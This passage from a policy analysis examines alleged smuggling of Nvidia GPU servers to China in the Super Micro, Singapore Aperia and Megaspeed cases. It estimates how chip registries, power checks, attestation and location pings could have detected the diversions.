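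Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Department of Justice says at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. How much of the rest went there is less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which tries to estimate all chip smuggling to China, notes that the indictment describes "most" of Company-1's servers as diverted. Epoch therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth reached China.

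### The replicas in the warehouse

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped Company-1's executives control what the auditors could see (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment).

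Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of dummy servers for auditors to inspect at the places where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. The Department of Justice has published photographs of some of them, taken in a warehouse that Company-1 had rented, in connection with an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. By then, the real servers had gone to China.

In December 2025 the Commerce Department checked for itself whether the servers were where the exporter had said. According to the indictment, Sun and another broker had unboxed some of the same replicas before the inspection. They used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers, put stickers on the replicas and the boxes, and repacked everything in Super Micro's packaging. Surveillance cameras filmed them. During the inspection, Sun allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer. The Department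 of Justice does not say whether the replicas convinced anyone.

It is also unclear where the stickers came from. In a letter released the day after the unsealing, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga wrote that the perpetrators took them from the original servers (Office of Senator Cotton, 2026). The Department of Justice's account is less specific. The replicas had already been through one audit, so the two men handling the stickers may instead have been relabelling the machines to match a different list. Either way, an inspector reading the stickers would find the serial numbers he expected.

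### A registry that believes the buyer

If BIS had run a chip registry from the start of 2024 and required both sellers and buyers to report every sale, the registry would never have raised a flag. Super Micro's and Company-1's reports would have matched each other and the customs papers, and Company-1 would not have reported the shipments to China.

Suppose the registry also requires the buyer to name the data centre where each server will run and state how much electrical power is available there. An official can then compare the power the servers need with the power the site has. Servers with eight of these chips use so much electricity that even a rough comparison can be useful.

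The Department of Justice gives the value of the servers but not their total number, so estimating the number requires a price per server. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a defendant in another US prosecution ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, an average of $227,000 each, though the seller never completed the sale. The price is relevant because CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* matches a model number in that indictment to a GPU server that Super Micro sells. Only 600 of the 750 servers contained controlled chips. If the other 150 had cost nothing, the controlled ones would have cost $283,000 each, so their true average was probably between $227,000 and $283,000.

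Epoch AI estimates that Company-1's $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 GPUs. At eight to a server, that is 10,000 servers at $250,000 each, which fits the range. The calculation below uses that price as its main assumption:

$2.5 billion / $250,000 = 10,000 servers

For power, assume 12 kilowatts (kW) per server at full load. Nvidia lists a maximum of about 10 kW for its own eight-GPU H100 machine and about 14 kW for the B200 version, and Epoch assumes that half of Company-1's GPUs were B200s. Super Micro's machines may differ a little. The servers would then need:

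10,000 × 12 kW = 120 megawatts (MW)

That estimate excludes cooling and assumes that Company-1 spent all the money on eight-GPU servers, with nothing for network equipment or spare parts, and planned to run them all at once. The price is the weaker of the two assumptions, since B200 servers probably cost more than H100 servers did in 2023, so the table also includes a price twice as high.

| Assumed price per server | Servers for $2.5 billion | Power at 10 kW each | Power at 12 kW each | Power at 14 kW each |
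|---|---|---|---|---|
| $227,000 | 11,000 | 110 MW | 132 MW | 154 MW |
| $250,000 | 10,000 | 100 MW | 120 MW | 140 MW |
| $283,000 | 8,800 | 88 MW | 106 MW | 123 MW |
| $500,000 | 5,000 | 50 MW | 60 MW | 70 MW |

Even the lowest figure, 50 MW, would mean a large data centre. *Pegatron unit ASRock Rack wins order to supply 587 GPU servers* (Jing, 2026) describes a contract to equip a site near Bangkok with 587 B200 servers, which need about 8 MW at 14 kW each. Company-1 would have bought about 17 times as many servers. The supplier and the buyer in the Bangkok deal announced the order and named the site, so an official checking on it would at least have known where to look.

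The same prices help resolve a discrepancy in the Department of Justice's press release, where an FBI official refers to "hundreds of servers" diverted to China but prosecutors describe thousands of replicas. At $250,000 each, the $510 million worth of servers diverted in the spring of 2025 comes to about 2,000. The average price would have to exceed $510,000 for the number to be below 1,000. "Thousands" is therefore more plausible, even counting only the shipments from those few weeks.

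### When the electricity runs out

The power check would not have flagged Company-1's first orders. A $50 million order buys 200 servers, which need 2.4 MW, and many ordinary data centres have that much power to spare. The check flags a buyer only when its total purchases need more power than the site it has named can supply.

Suppose Company-1 had declared a data centre with 20 MW available, enough for about 1,670 servers costing roughly $417 million in total. Its first order beyond that number would have raised a flag, after only a sixth of its eventual purchases. Super Micro or BIS could then have stopped the remaining $2.1 billion in sales, or at least asked where those servers were supposed to go. The servers already sold might well have been in China by then.

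Company-1 could have avoided that flag by declaring a bigger site. Prosecutors allege something similar: that Chang helped to produce false lease agreements that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data centre space for everything it was buying. This suggests that people inside Super Micro were already asking how Company-1 could house so many servers, and that the defendants responded with forged documents. A registry that accepted the same leases would have been just as easy to deceive.

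The check therefore depends on a reliable source for the capacity figure. An official would have to ask the data centre's owner or electricity supplier whether Company-1 had 120 MW there. A registry organised by site would also help, because it would show when the tenants of a 40 MW building had together registered 100 MW of servers. Epoch AI quotes the indictment as alleging that Company-1 could not "store or use the massive quantities of servers it was purchasing". If that is right, a phone call to the data centre's owner might have been enough to reveal that Company-1 lacked the capacity.

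There are ways around this too. A landlord could be part of the scheme. The brokers could have divided the orders among twenty front companies, each with a small, believable data centre, though they would then have needed twenty sets of executives willing to lie. The easiest excuse is that the data centre isn't finished yet and the servers are waiting in a warehouse. New data centres often open late, so an official could not immediately dismiss this. But a buyer who leaves hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers in boxes loses money every month, so the excuse looks more suspicious the longer the delay lasts.

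### Switching on one machine

A replica has no chip that could pass attestation, but inspectors in this case would not have needed that check. The Department of Justice describes the replicas as non-working, so they would have failed to turn on.

The inspectors would not have needed a large sample either. If every machine in the warehouse was a replica, any machine they picked would have failed the test. If the defendants had kept one real server for every nine replicas, a single random test would have had a 90 per cent chance of finding a replica, and two tests a 99 per cent chance.

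One server that fails to start is not quite proof that the servers are dummies, since new servers sometimes arrive broken. The inspectors could have opened it to check for GPUs, or tested a few more servers. They would also have needed electricity, and a warehouse may not have a suitable supply for an eight-GPU server. But a server that only has to start up and sign a message draws much less than its maximum power, and the inspectors could have brought a generator or taken the server to a nearby data centre.

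Even if switching the machines on would have exposed these dummies, attestation matters because smugglers who expected that check would build better replicas. They could put cheap, unrestricted GPUs in a real Super Micro case and program the machine to display the expected model names and serial numbers. The replica would start normally and satisfy an inspector who only looked at the screen, but it could not produce a signature from the right key.

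A still better replica could pass the inspector's random number over the internet to the real server in China, which would sign it and send back a genuine signature. Inspectors can prevent this by disconnecting the machine from every network before the test, including any hidden wireless link, or by timing the reply, since a reply from China takes longer than one from the same room.

Super Micro ran the August audit, and the Commerce Department ran the December inspection. Chang had allegedly chosen a friendly auditor for the August audit. Such an auditor could have tested only the machines he was shown, or reported a test that never took place. Attestation would have helped there only if someone outside the company had picked the serial numbers and the auditor had to send that person the signed replies. In December, if the prosecutors' account is right, an officer who chose one box at random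 and insisted on seeing the machine run would have exposed the replicas that day.

Either inspection would have come too late for the servers diverted that spring, which had left at least two months before August. A failed test in August could still have stopped later sales to Company-1, although the Department of Justice does not say how much of the $2.5 billion came after that.

Cotton and Huizenga cited the case when they asked the Commerce Secretary to require technical measures against diversion without waiting for their Chip Security Act to pass. They described the act as requiring location verification, but the version Huizenga proposed in June would also allow an audit that only compares stickers with a list, and the dummy servers could pass such an audit.

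### Thousands of servers that never replied

If the ping-based location check had required every chip to send its first reply within 60 days of delivery, the first sign of trouble would probably have been a growing list of chips that had never replied. The landmark servers would probably never have measured a suspicious distance, because the replicas could not reply and the customers in China had strong reason to block the landmarks' messages.

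If the servers that went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 reached Company-1 in those same weeks, their deadlines would have fallen between late June and mid-July. By then, about 2,000 servers containing 16,000 GPUs would have been overdue, some weeks before Super Micro's August audit but well after the servers had gone to China.

Missing replies from servers delivered earlier could have alerted BIS before those servers left. The Department of Justice does not break down the $2.5 billion by year. Suppose that only a fifth of it, $500 million, paid for servers that arrived in 2024. That is 2,000 servers, and any that had not replied would have been overdue by 1 March 2025. If half of them had gone to China, BIS would have had a list of 1,000 overdue servers nearly two months before the shipments worth $510 million began. It could have asked Super Micro to stop selling to Company-1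 until the missing servers replied. This early warning is the most valuable thing a ping system could have provided in this case, and it does not require measuring distance.

A list like this would not have proved diversion, however. Company-1 could have said that the servers had sent no signal because they were still in their boxes, and it had a warehouse full of boxed replicas to support that claim. To disprove it, BIS would have had to send someone to the warehouse to switch on a few machines.

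Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious and stopped shipments, but prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang got them moving again. If the ping system had reported only to Super Micro, the two men might have overcome concerns about overdue replies too.

Smugglers who knew about the 60-day deadline could also have met it. They would have needed a room in Southeast Asia with about half a megawatt of power, enough to run 40 servers at a time. They could have connected one batch, waited for the chips to reply to the landmarks, then packed the servers up and brought in the next batch. At two hours a batch, 2,000 servers would have taken 50 batches and about 100 hours of running time. Each chip would have given a fast, genuine reply from the right region, and the system would have recorded it as present there just before it left for China.

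A rule that requires only one reply is therefore weak. If the chips had been required to reply every month, the servers that left in mid-May would have been overdue by mid-June, and the smugglers could not have repeated the trick without bringing the servers back.

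## Would tracking have shown where Singapore's disputed servers went?

Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say the servers went to China. Singapore's authorities have traced the servers in their own case through Singapore to Malaysia, but have not said where they ended up. They have charged five people and six companies over how the accused bought and resold the servers. A court could convict all of the accused without deciding whether any of the servers reached China.

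A chip registry that recorded every resale would have flagged a problem in May 2024, about nine months before the first arrests. Police say that a company that had promised its suppliers to use the servers itself began selling them to other Singapore firms that month. Location checks could have shown whether the servers stayed in Malaysia, but only for chips whose holders let them respond. This assumes that the servers contained chips subject to US export controls, which Singapore's officials have presented as their assessment and not as a fact.

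### Who faces which charges

Police arrested three men in raids on 26 February 2025, after an anonymous tip, and charged them with fraud the next day. They were Alan Wei Zhaolun, chief executive of the Singapore technology company Aperia International; Aaron Woon Guo Jie, its head of sales; and Li Ming, a Chinese national who allegedly controlled another Singapore company, Luxuriate Your Life. The Edge Singapore reported that police were investigating 22 individuals and companies in all. Prosecutors revised the charges a week later to specify the victims. *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*, by Lok and Kok, reports that the new charges accused Wei and Woon of conspiring to defraud Dell and Super Micro in 2024, and Li of defrauding Super Micro in 2023.

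On 2 April 2026, prosecutors charged Jenny Lim, Aperia International's chief financial officer, with conspiring with Wei and Woon to deceive Dell, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). In July, they added charges against all four people, named Asus as a third supplier allegedly deceived, and charged companies for the first time. The three executives allegedly told suppliers between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia Group company would be the end user, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). Li allegedly told Super Micro in November 2023 that he was only an employee of Luxuriate Your Life, and that the firm planned to keep the servers and rent them out.

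The Singapore Police Force announced the newest charges on 13 November 2026 in *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026). They concern Superphi and NJ Global Financial, two firms that bought from Aperia International. Shi Bingzhe was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. According to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026), police allege that the firms acquired 917 servers in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. The police treat the purchases as money laundering because the firms allegedly had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the benefits of Aperia International's fraud.

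| Accused | Role | Charges by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Chief executive, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Head of sales, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Aperia International | Buyer of servers | 5 of fraud |
| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | Buyer of servers | 2 of fraud |
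| A-Speed Infotech | Buyer of servers | 1 of fraud |
| Li Ming | Alleged controller, Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud, 3 of other offences |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Buyer of servers | 2 of fraud |
| Shi Bingzhe | Officer of Superphi and NJ Global Financial | 41 of money laundering |
| Superphi | Buyer from Aperia International | 6 of money laundering |
| NJ Global Financial | Buyer from Aperia International | 35 of money laundering |

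These are all allegations. Wei pleaded not guilty on 6 July 2026, and his lawyer called the charges "misconceived", according to Gao, in *Singapore files new charges in Nvidia chip fraud case*. At that point Woon, Lim and Li had not said how they would plead. Shi and his two companies return to court on 4 January 2027. Prosecutors do not accuse Nvidia or the three suppliers of wrongdoing.

Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, quotes a statement from Wei's lawyers that he and the Aperia companies will contest every charge, and that they want the authorities to consider the "regulatory flux" of the period. The American rules changed several times, but those changes are more relevant to whether a particular export was allowed than to whether an Aperia company intended to use the servers it was buying.

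### Why a conviction would not reveal the destination

Singapore has not charged anyone with breaking US export law. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) says that the country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expects companies to take them into account. Singapore prosecutes dishonesty under its own penal code, which allows up to 20 years in prison for each charge of fraud by false representation.

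The alleged fraud lies in what the executives told the suppliers. If Aperia International assured Dell that it would use the servers while planning to sell them, the statement was false wherever the servers went. The destination matters far more under US law. In 2024 a shipment to a genuine Malaysian company generally needed no US licence, so the executives could be guilty of fraud in Singapore even if every server is still running lawfully in Malaysia.

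The executives allegedly lied about who would have the servers, so a location check, which measures where a chip is, would not test the central claim in these charges.

### The route as far as Malaysia

Four days after the first charges, Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said that Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia. He did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the final destination, though there was some basis for thinking that the servers had gone elsewhere, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). He could not say how many there were. "We have no visibility beyond our borders", he said, and Singapore had asked the United States and Malaysia for information. Malaysia's trade ministry said that it was also investigating, according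 to Bernama's *Miti investigating allegation Nvidia's AI chips moved to Malaysia from Singapore*.

Twenty months later, the Ministry of Home Affairs still named no final destination. Its statement of 12 November 2026 deals mainly with Megaspeed, one of several companies that police and customs began investigating in February 2025. It describes the same route, in which companies under investigation bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia without putting them on the Singapore market. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations. They could not tell from the declarations alone and needed records from the countries the servers came from and went to. The ministry complains that Super Micro gave limited cooperation and that repeated requests to US authorities since July 2025 have produced little information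 about the company.

Even a basic registry could have saved time once the investigation began. If an independent body had held the serial number, first buyer and declared site of every server, police could have asked it in February 2025 what the 22 suspects had bought. They would have had a count and a list of machines for Malaysian officials to look for. But the registry's keeper would have had to be willing to share its records. BIS is an American agency, and Singapore says American help has been limited.

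The registry would also have to record where chips are installed, not where they are billed. Tan (2026) reports in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* that 22 per cent of Nvidia's billings in one quarter were to Singapore, while products sold to Singapore and physically delivered there made up less than 1 per cent of its revenue. A registry built from invoices would have placed about a fifth of Nvidia's business in Singapore, although Nvidia delivered very little there.

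### The sale that broke the promise

A registry would have shown nothing odd when Aperia International placed an order, because the company would have named itself as the end user and its reports would have matched Dell's. Checking whether it had enough power to run the servers would also have been less useful than in the Super Micro case. At 12 kW each, 917 eight-GPU servers would need about 11 MW, which a single data centre can supply. *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case* (Boult, 2026) puts the purchases at more than $100 million, or at least $109,000 a server. That minimum is less than half the $250,000 assumed for Super Micro's machines, so some of the 917 may have been smaller and needed less power.

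A registry could have been most useful for detecting the resale. The charge sheets that Lok and Kok quote refer to a promise that the items "would not be transferred" to anyone but the authorised recipient or end users. If a registry had stored this promise with the serial numbers, any record showing Superphi or NJ Global Financial as the new holder would have contradicted it, and nobody would have had to judge whether the buyer seemed suspicious.

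The alleged sales averaged about 22 servers each:

917 / 41 ≈ 22

If the first sale was of average size and somebody had reported it, officials would have been warned in May 2024, with about 895 servers still to be sold. BIS could have told the three suppliers to stop shipping to Aperia until it explained the sale. Aperia may already have had some of the 895 in stock, since the alleged false statements began in November 2023, but a halt would have prevented later purchases. Officials could also have checked who owned the two buyers. If either had a Chinese parent company, the transfer to it needed a US licence even though the servers were still in Singapore.

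Much depends on Aperia having declared itself the end user, because a company registered as a reseller would be expected to pass the servers on. If Aperia had registered as a reseller, the registry would have asked for the next holder, and Superphi could have registered as the end user. Luxuriate Your Life's alleged story was harder to disprove, because a company that says it will lease out its servers has already explained why others are using them. To test that story, a registry would need the name of each customer and the location of each machine, and someone would have to check them.

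### If nobody recorded the resale

Nobody in the alleged chain had much reason to report a sale. A report from Aperia International would have shown that it had broken its promise, and the two buyers allegedly had reason to believe that the servers came from a fraud. If none of the three had reported the sales, the registry would have kept listing 917 servers under Aperia's name at whatever site the company had declared.

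A duty to report would carry a penalty, but a modest fine for a late registry entry would not have deterred someone making profits as large as those alleged. Police say that Wei put about S$38 million (roughly $29 million) in proceeds of crime towards a house worth S$55 million.

Suppliers could give buyers a reason to register their servers. Dell, for example, could limit warranty repairs to a server's registered holder, in which case NJ Global Financial would have wanted to be registered. That would put pressure on a buyer who planned to run the servers openly, but it would matter less to a customer in China who could not lawfully have them and did not expect Dell to repair them.

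Customs papers could also have exposed an unreported sale. If NJ Global Financial had exported servers that the registry still listed as Aperia's, the exporter's name would not have matched the registered holder's. Singapore's customs officers could have noticed this only if the export declaration included serial numbers and they could look them up in the registry. A declaration that gave only the number and value of the servers would not have identified which ones were being exported. Aperia could also have exported the servers in its own name, in which case the names would have matched.

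Without a report or a customs match, someone would have had to visit the declared site. Aperia's total purchases are not public, but suppose it bought 2,000 servers and 917 were missing. An inspector who chose five of the 2,000 at random and used attestation to check their identities would have had a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The inspection would have revealed much less if the servers had changed owners without being moved. Companies often rent space in the same data centre, and a server that NJ Global Financial had bought and left in its rack would still pass attestation, so the inspector would also have to ask who was paying for the rack.

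### A reply from Malaysia, from China or from nowhere

Pings could have tested the servers' location even if every company had hidden the sales. Interpreting a reply would have required knowing which site Aperia had declared, and the police statements do not give it.

Kuala Lumpur is about 310 km from Singapore, so a signal takes at least 2.1 ms to travel from one to the other and back. If a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur had received a chip's signed reply after 1.5 ms, the chip would have been within 225 km of that landmark, and therefore in neither Singapore nor China. If Aperia had declared a Singapore data centre, the reply would have shown that the server had moved. If it had declared a site in Kuala Lumpur, the reply would have matched the registry and raised no flag, even if someone else had bought the server in the meantime.

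The shortest crossing, from Singapore to Johor Bahru in Malaysia, would be difficult to detect. Johor Bahru is close to many of Malaysia's data centres and only about 20 km from central Singapore, while CSET estimates that location checks are accurate to about 32 km at best. A server that Aperia had declared in Singapore could have kept passing these checks after being moved to Johor Bahru. That may not matter much to the US authorities, whose main concern is China, but it would hide the first border crossing from Singapore's police, who are investigating false declarations.

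A fast reply from Malaysia would still have been valuable in March 2025. Shanmugam had asked whether the servers went any further than Malaysia, and each fast reply would have shown that the chip sending it was there that day. Investigators would have needed monthly replies to keep that information up to date.

A reply from China would have shown most clearly where the servers went, if a landmark was close enough. A reply reaching a landmark in Hong Kong within 1 ms would have put the chip within 150 km, an area that includes Hong Kong, Macau and Shenzhen, all places where the chip needed a US licence. The reply's signature would have identified the chip, and the registry would have linked the chip to Aperia and to the supplier that sold it. A slow reply to a landmark in Singapore would have proved little. A customer in China who knew about the check would probably have blocked it, so a reply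 from there would most likely have come from a buyer who didn't know the server could report its position.

The most likely result was no reply, whether a server had gone to China or was sitting in a crate in Johor Bahru. A missing reply could still have drawn attention early. If Aperia had received a server in May 2024, and the rules required a first reply within 60 days, the server would have been overdue by 30 July at the latest, almost seven months before the raids. Servers that arrived in February 2025 would not have been overdue until April, after police had made arrests.

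Investigators would have learned more from a chip that had sent at least one response before it stopped responding. If a server responded from Kuala Lumpur on 1 August and missed its next scheduled response on 1 September, police could give Malaysia the serial number and ask for warehouse and shipping records for that city and month. They would still need the records to show whether the server had left, because it could have broken down or been switched off. In March 2025, by contrast, Singapore was asking about an unknown number of servers that might have gone anywhere.

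### Malaysia's permit rule

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 for the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin. A catch-all provision of the act also requires companies to give at least 30 days' notice before shipping an unlisted item that they know or suspect will be misused.

The rule came roughly five months after the last of the 917 alleged sales, so it created no record of servers that had already left Malaysia. It does help with any that were still there. Before the rule, a registry would have correctly recorded a shipment from Malaysia to China only if the smuggler reported it honestly. Now a server that leaves lawfully should have a permit on file with a government that can send officers to the warehouse.

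It also gives Malaysia a clearer offence to prosecute. In March 2025, according to Lok and Kok, Malaysia was still investigating whether anyone had broken its laws. Shanmugam made a similar point about the whole route, saying that each country could enforce only its own laws. If an unlicensed server left Malaysia for China after 14 July 2025, Malaysian prosecutors would no longer need to prove that somebody had lied about its end user, or to rely on American export law.

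Smugglers will not apply for export permits, and they can describe a GPU server as an ordinary computer. Most servers in Malaysia have no permit because they are staying there, so a missing permit alone is not evidence of smuggling. It becomes useful when combined with the other designs. If the registry lists a server at a Malaysian site, its chips have stopped replying and nobody has obtained a permit to export it, the server should still be in the country, and Malaysian officers can ask the registered holder to show it to them.

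## Could an inventory check settle what happened to Megaspeed's chips?

Singapore's police began investigating Megaspeed International in February 2025, the same month they arrested the first Aperia defendants. As of early December 2026, no prosecutor has announced charges against the company. Customs records suggest that Megaspeed imported tens of thousands more Nvidia chips than Nvidia's staff saw in its data centres. The company has promised a full count.

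An honest count could show whether the chips are in Southeast Asia now. If all of them are there, the main reason for suspecting that they went to China would disappear. The count could not show where the chips had been earlier, who had used them over the internet, or whether Megaspeed was really a Chinese company. If it was, some of the sales could be illegal even if no chip ever left Malaysia.

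### What the governments have said

Megaspeed rents out computing power. It was a Singapore company called 7Road International, linked to a Chinese gaming group, until it took its current name in March 2023. Its subsidiaries include Speedmatrix in Malaysia.

The official American account is the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), dated 17 November. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Department of Justice now leads a criminal investigation. The statement promises action against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which leaves open whether there was any.

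Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. In February 2026 police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed an offence over those declarations, but they warned her for giving them inaccurate information about her role. The Ministry of Home Affairs says that the investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, and that none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

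Malaysia's trade ministry is investigating whether any chips imported into the country left it lawfully, according to Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the inquiry concerns hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary.

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other firms to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. Sellers now need a licence to supply them with anything covered by the export regulations, and BIS will normally refuse it. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the rule's reason, a "significant risk" that the firms are or will become involved in diversion. BIS did not have to prove that diversion had happened, and did not claim in the rule that it had.

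### How many chips are in dispute

The most detailed import figures come from Bloomberg. According to an account of its December 2025 investigation, republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Malaysian and Indonesian customs records show that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including 136,000 GPUs, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025. More than half of the hardware was from the Blackwell generation, and most of the Blackwell chips had arrived at least six months earlier.

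Other totals measure different things. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports $2 billion in early purchases, mostly through the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US sanctions. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) cites reports of more than $4.8 billion in purchases over two years. The $12 billion in reported deals is not a count of imported chips either.

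Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's data centres and saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs, according to the account on MEXC. If "more than half" refers to the number of chips, Megaspeed had imported at least 68,000 of them, and more than 60,000 were elsewhere. Nvidia said it had also inspected warehouses and that the hardware had not gone to China. In November 2025 it said that the GPUs "are where they are supposed to be". But Nvidia declined to tell Bloomberg whether the number in the warehouses matched the number missing from the data centres.

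That number would have gone a long way towards resolving the dispute. The average price of the imported hardware was about $34,000 per GPU:

$4.6 billion / 136,000 ≈ $33,800

At that price, 60,000 GPUs in storage would be worth about $2 billion. A company might leave that much hardware idle because its data centres were late, but the delay would be expensive. Some support for this explanation comes from a letter that Senator Cotton's office published in October 2025, which cites a press report that US officials had found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre.

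The customs figures could also exaggerate the gap. A server that Megaspeed imported into Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia could appear in both countries' records. Megaspeed could also have sold some servers lawfully to another Malaysian company, or kept some at sites Nvidia did not visit. Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China, according to Thairath Online, and Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls.

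### What the official visits found

BIS visited Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, with Singapore's help. The Ministry of Home Affairs calls the visit a voluntary "post-shipment verification", but neither government has said whether the officials saw any chips or how many they counted. If the officials visited only Megaspeed's premises in Singapore, they could have checked its paperwork and questioned its chief executive, but they would not have seen the servers that had gone on to Malaysia.

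Police in Indonesia had a clearer result when they raided Megaspeed's subsidiary there in early 2026. Soeriaatmadja (2026), in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, reports that the FBI had asked them to trace Nvidia chips, and that they found empty racks and no GPUs. Empty racks do not show whether the servers had gone to China, were in storage elsewhere or had never arrived. If a registry had listed particular servers at that address, the police would at least have known which ones to look for.

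Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that Bloomberg found $787 million of these later imports. Server makers and resellers may have delivered chips they had bought from Nvidia before June 2025, so the imports do not prove that Nvidia broke its own ban. But they show that a chip designer's ban doesn't stop other companies from delivering chips they already hold. A registry covering resales would have let Nvidia or BIS know about those deliveries in advance.

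### Where the servers could have run

The power check described for the Super Micro case is also useful here. At eight GPUs each, 136,000 GPUs would fill 17,000 servers. At 12 kW per server, running them all would take about 204 MW, before cooling:

17,000 × 12 kW = 204 MW

Speedmatrix leased 18 MW from DayOne, a large data centre operator, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). That is enough power for about 1,500 such servers, or 12,000 GPUs, less than a tenth of the imports. Megaspeed may have leased space elsewhere, so the other 124,000 aren't necessarily missing, but investigators could ask the company which other buildings could supply the remaining 186 MW.

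Electricity bills could also help show how many servers were running in the past. If DayOne's meters recorded Speedmatrix using 15 MW throughout 2025, roughly 1,250 servers were running there that year. The meters could not identify the servers, but unlike a new tracking system, they may already hold two years of readings.

### What Megaspeed's audit would have to count

On 12 November 2026 Megaspeed said it had hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and independently verify its export control practices, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). How much the census can settle depends on the list the auditors use and how they identify each chip.

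An inventory check based on Megaspeed's own accounts would miss any absent server that the company had left out of them. The auditors should start with the serial numbers that Nvidia, Inspur's American subsidiary and other sellers recorded when they shipped the hardware, then compare those with customs records. They would also need to find out who received each server that Megaspeed no longer has. A genuine sale to a Malaysian hospital would explain a missing server, but a sale to an unknown trading company would need more investigation.

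The method matters just as much:

| Method | What it can establish | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting boxes | How many boxes are at a site that day | Dummy servers, borrowed servers, boxes moved from a site already counted |
| Checking serial numbers | Whether the labels match the sellers' lists | Copied labels on other machines |
| Identity inspection | Whether the genuine chips are there that day | Where those chips were before |
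| Continuing ping record | On which dates each chip replied from near its declared site | Anything before the record began, and chips that are switched off |

Counting boxes would be the weakest option, since prosecutors say smugglers in the Super Micro case staged a warehouse full of replicas. Even an honest auditor could count the same servers twice if someone trucked them from one warehouse to another between visits. Checking serial numbers would expose the double counting unless someone had changed the labels, and attestation would expose changed labels too.

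A serial number list can also identify servers that turn up elsewhere. The server maker Gigabyte said on 30 November 2026 that a server found in Shanghai with banned Nvidia chips was one it had shipped to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). That server may have no connection to Megaspeed. With a registry, investigators could look up its last declared holder, and a buyer wrongly suspected of having owned it could use the record to rebut the suspicion.

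### How large a sample would be enough

An identity inspection could quickly show that a large number of chips were missing. If 30,000 of the 136,000 chips were gone (about 22 per cent), an inspector who tested 12 servers chosen at random from the sellers' lists would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. This assumes that whole servers had disappeared, not individual chips.

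It takes more tests to estimate how many are missing. For a random sample of n servers in which a share f is missing, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is roughly:

2 × √(f × (1 − f) / n)

If f is 22 per cent, 400 tests give a margin of about four percentage points. Across 17,000 servers, that is 700 servers, or 5,600 GPUs, either way. This would be precise enough to show whether Bloomberg's gap was real, but not to identify every missing machine.

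Clearing the company would also require testing many servers. If 300 randomly chosen servers all passed, the auditors could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent were missing. But 1 per cent of the imports is 170 servers, worth about $46 million, which is more than ten times the payments in the Tampa case. Testing every server would remove that uncertainty, but auditors would have to unpack and switch on those still in storage.

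Megaspeed is also the law firm's client, and it may be able to decide whether anyone else sees the results. The count would be more convincing if BIS or Malaysian officials chose the servers and received the signed replies directly.

### Why a count cannot replace a continuing record

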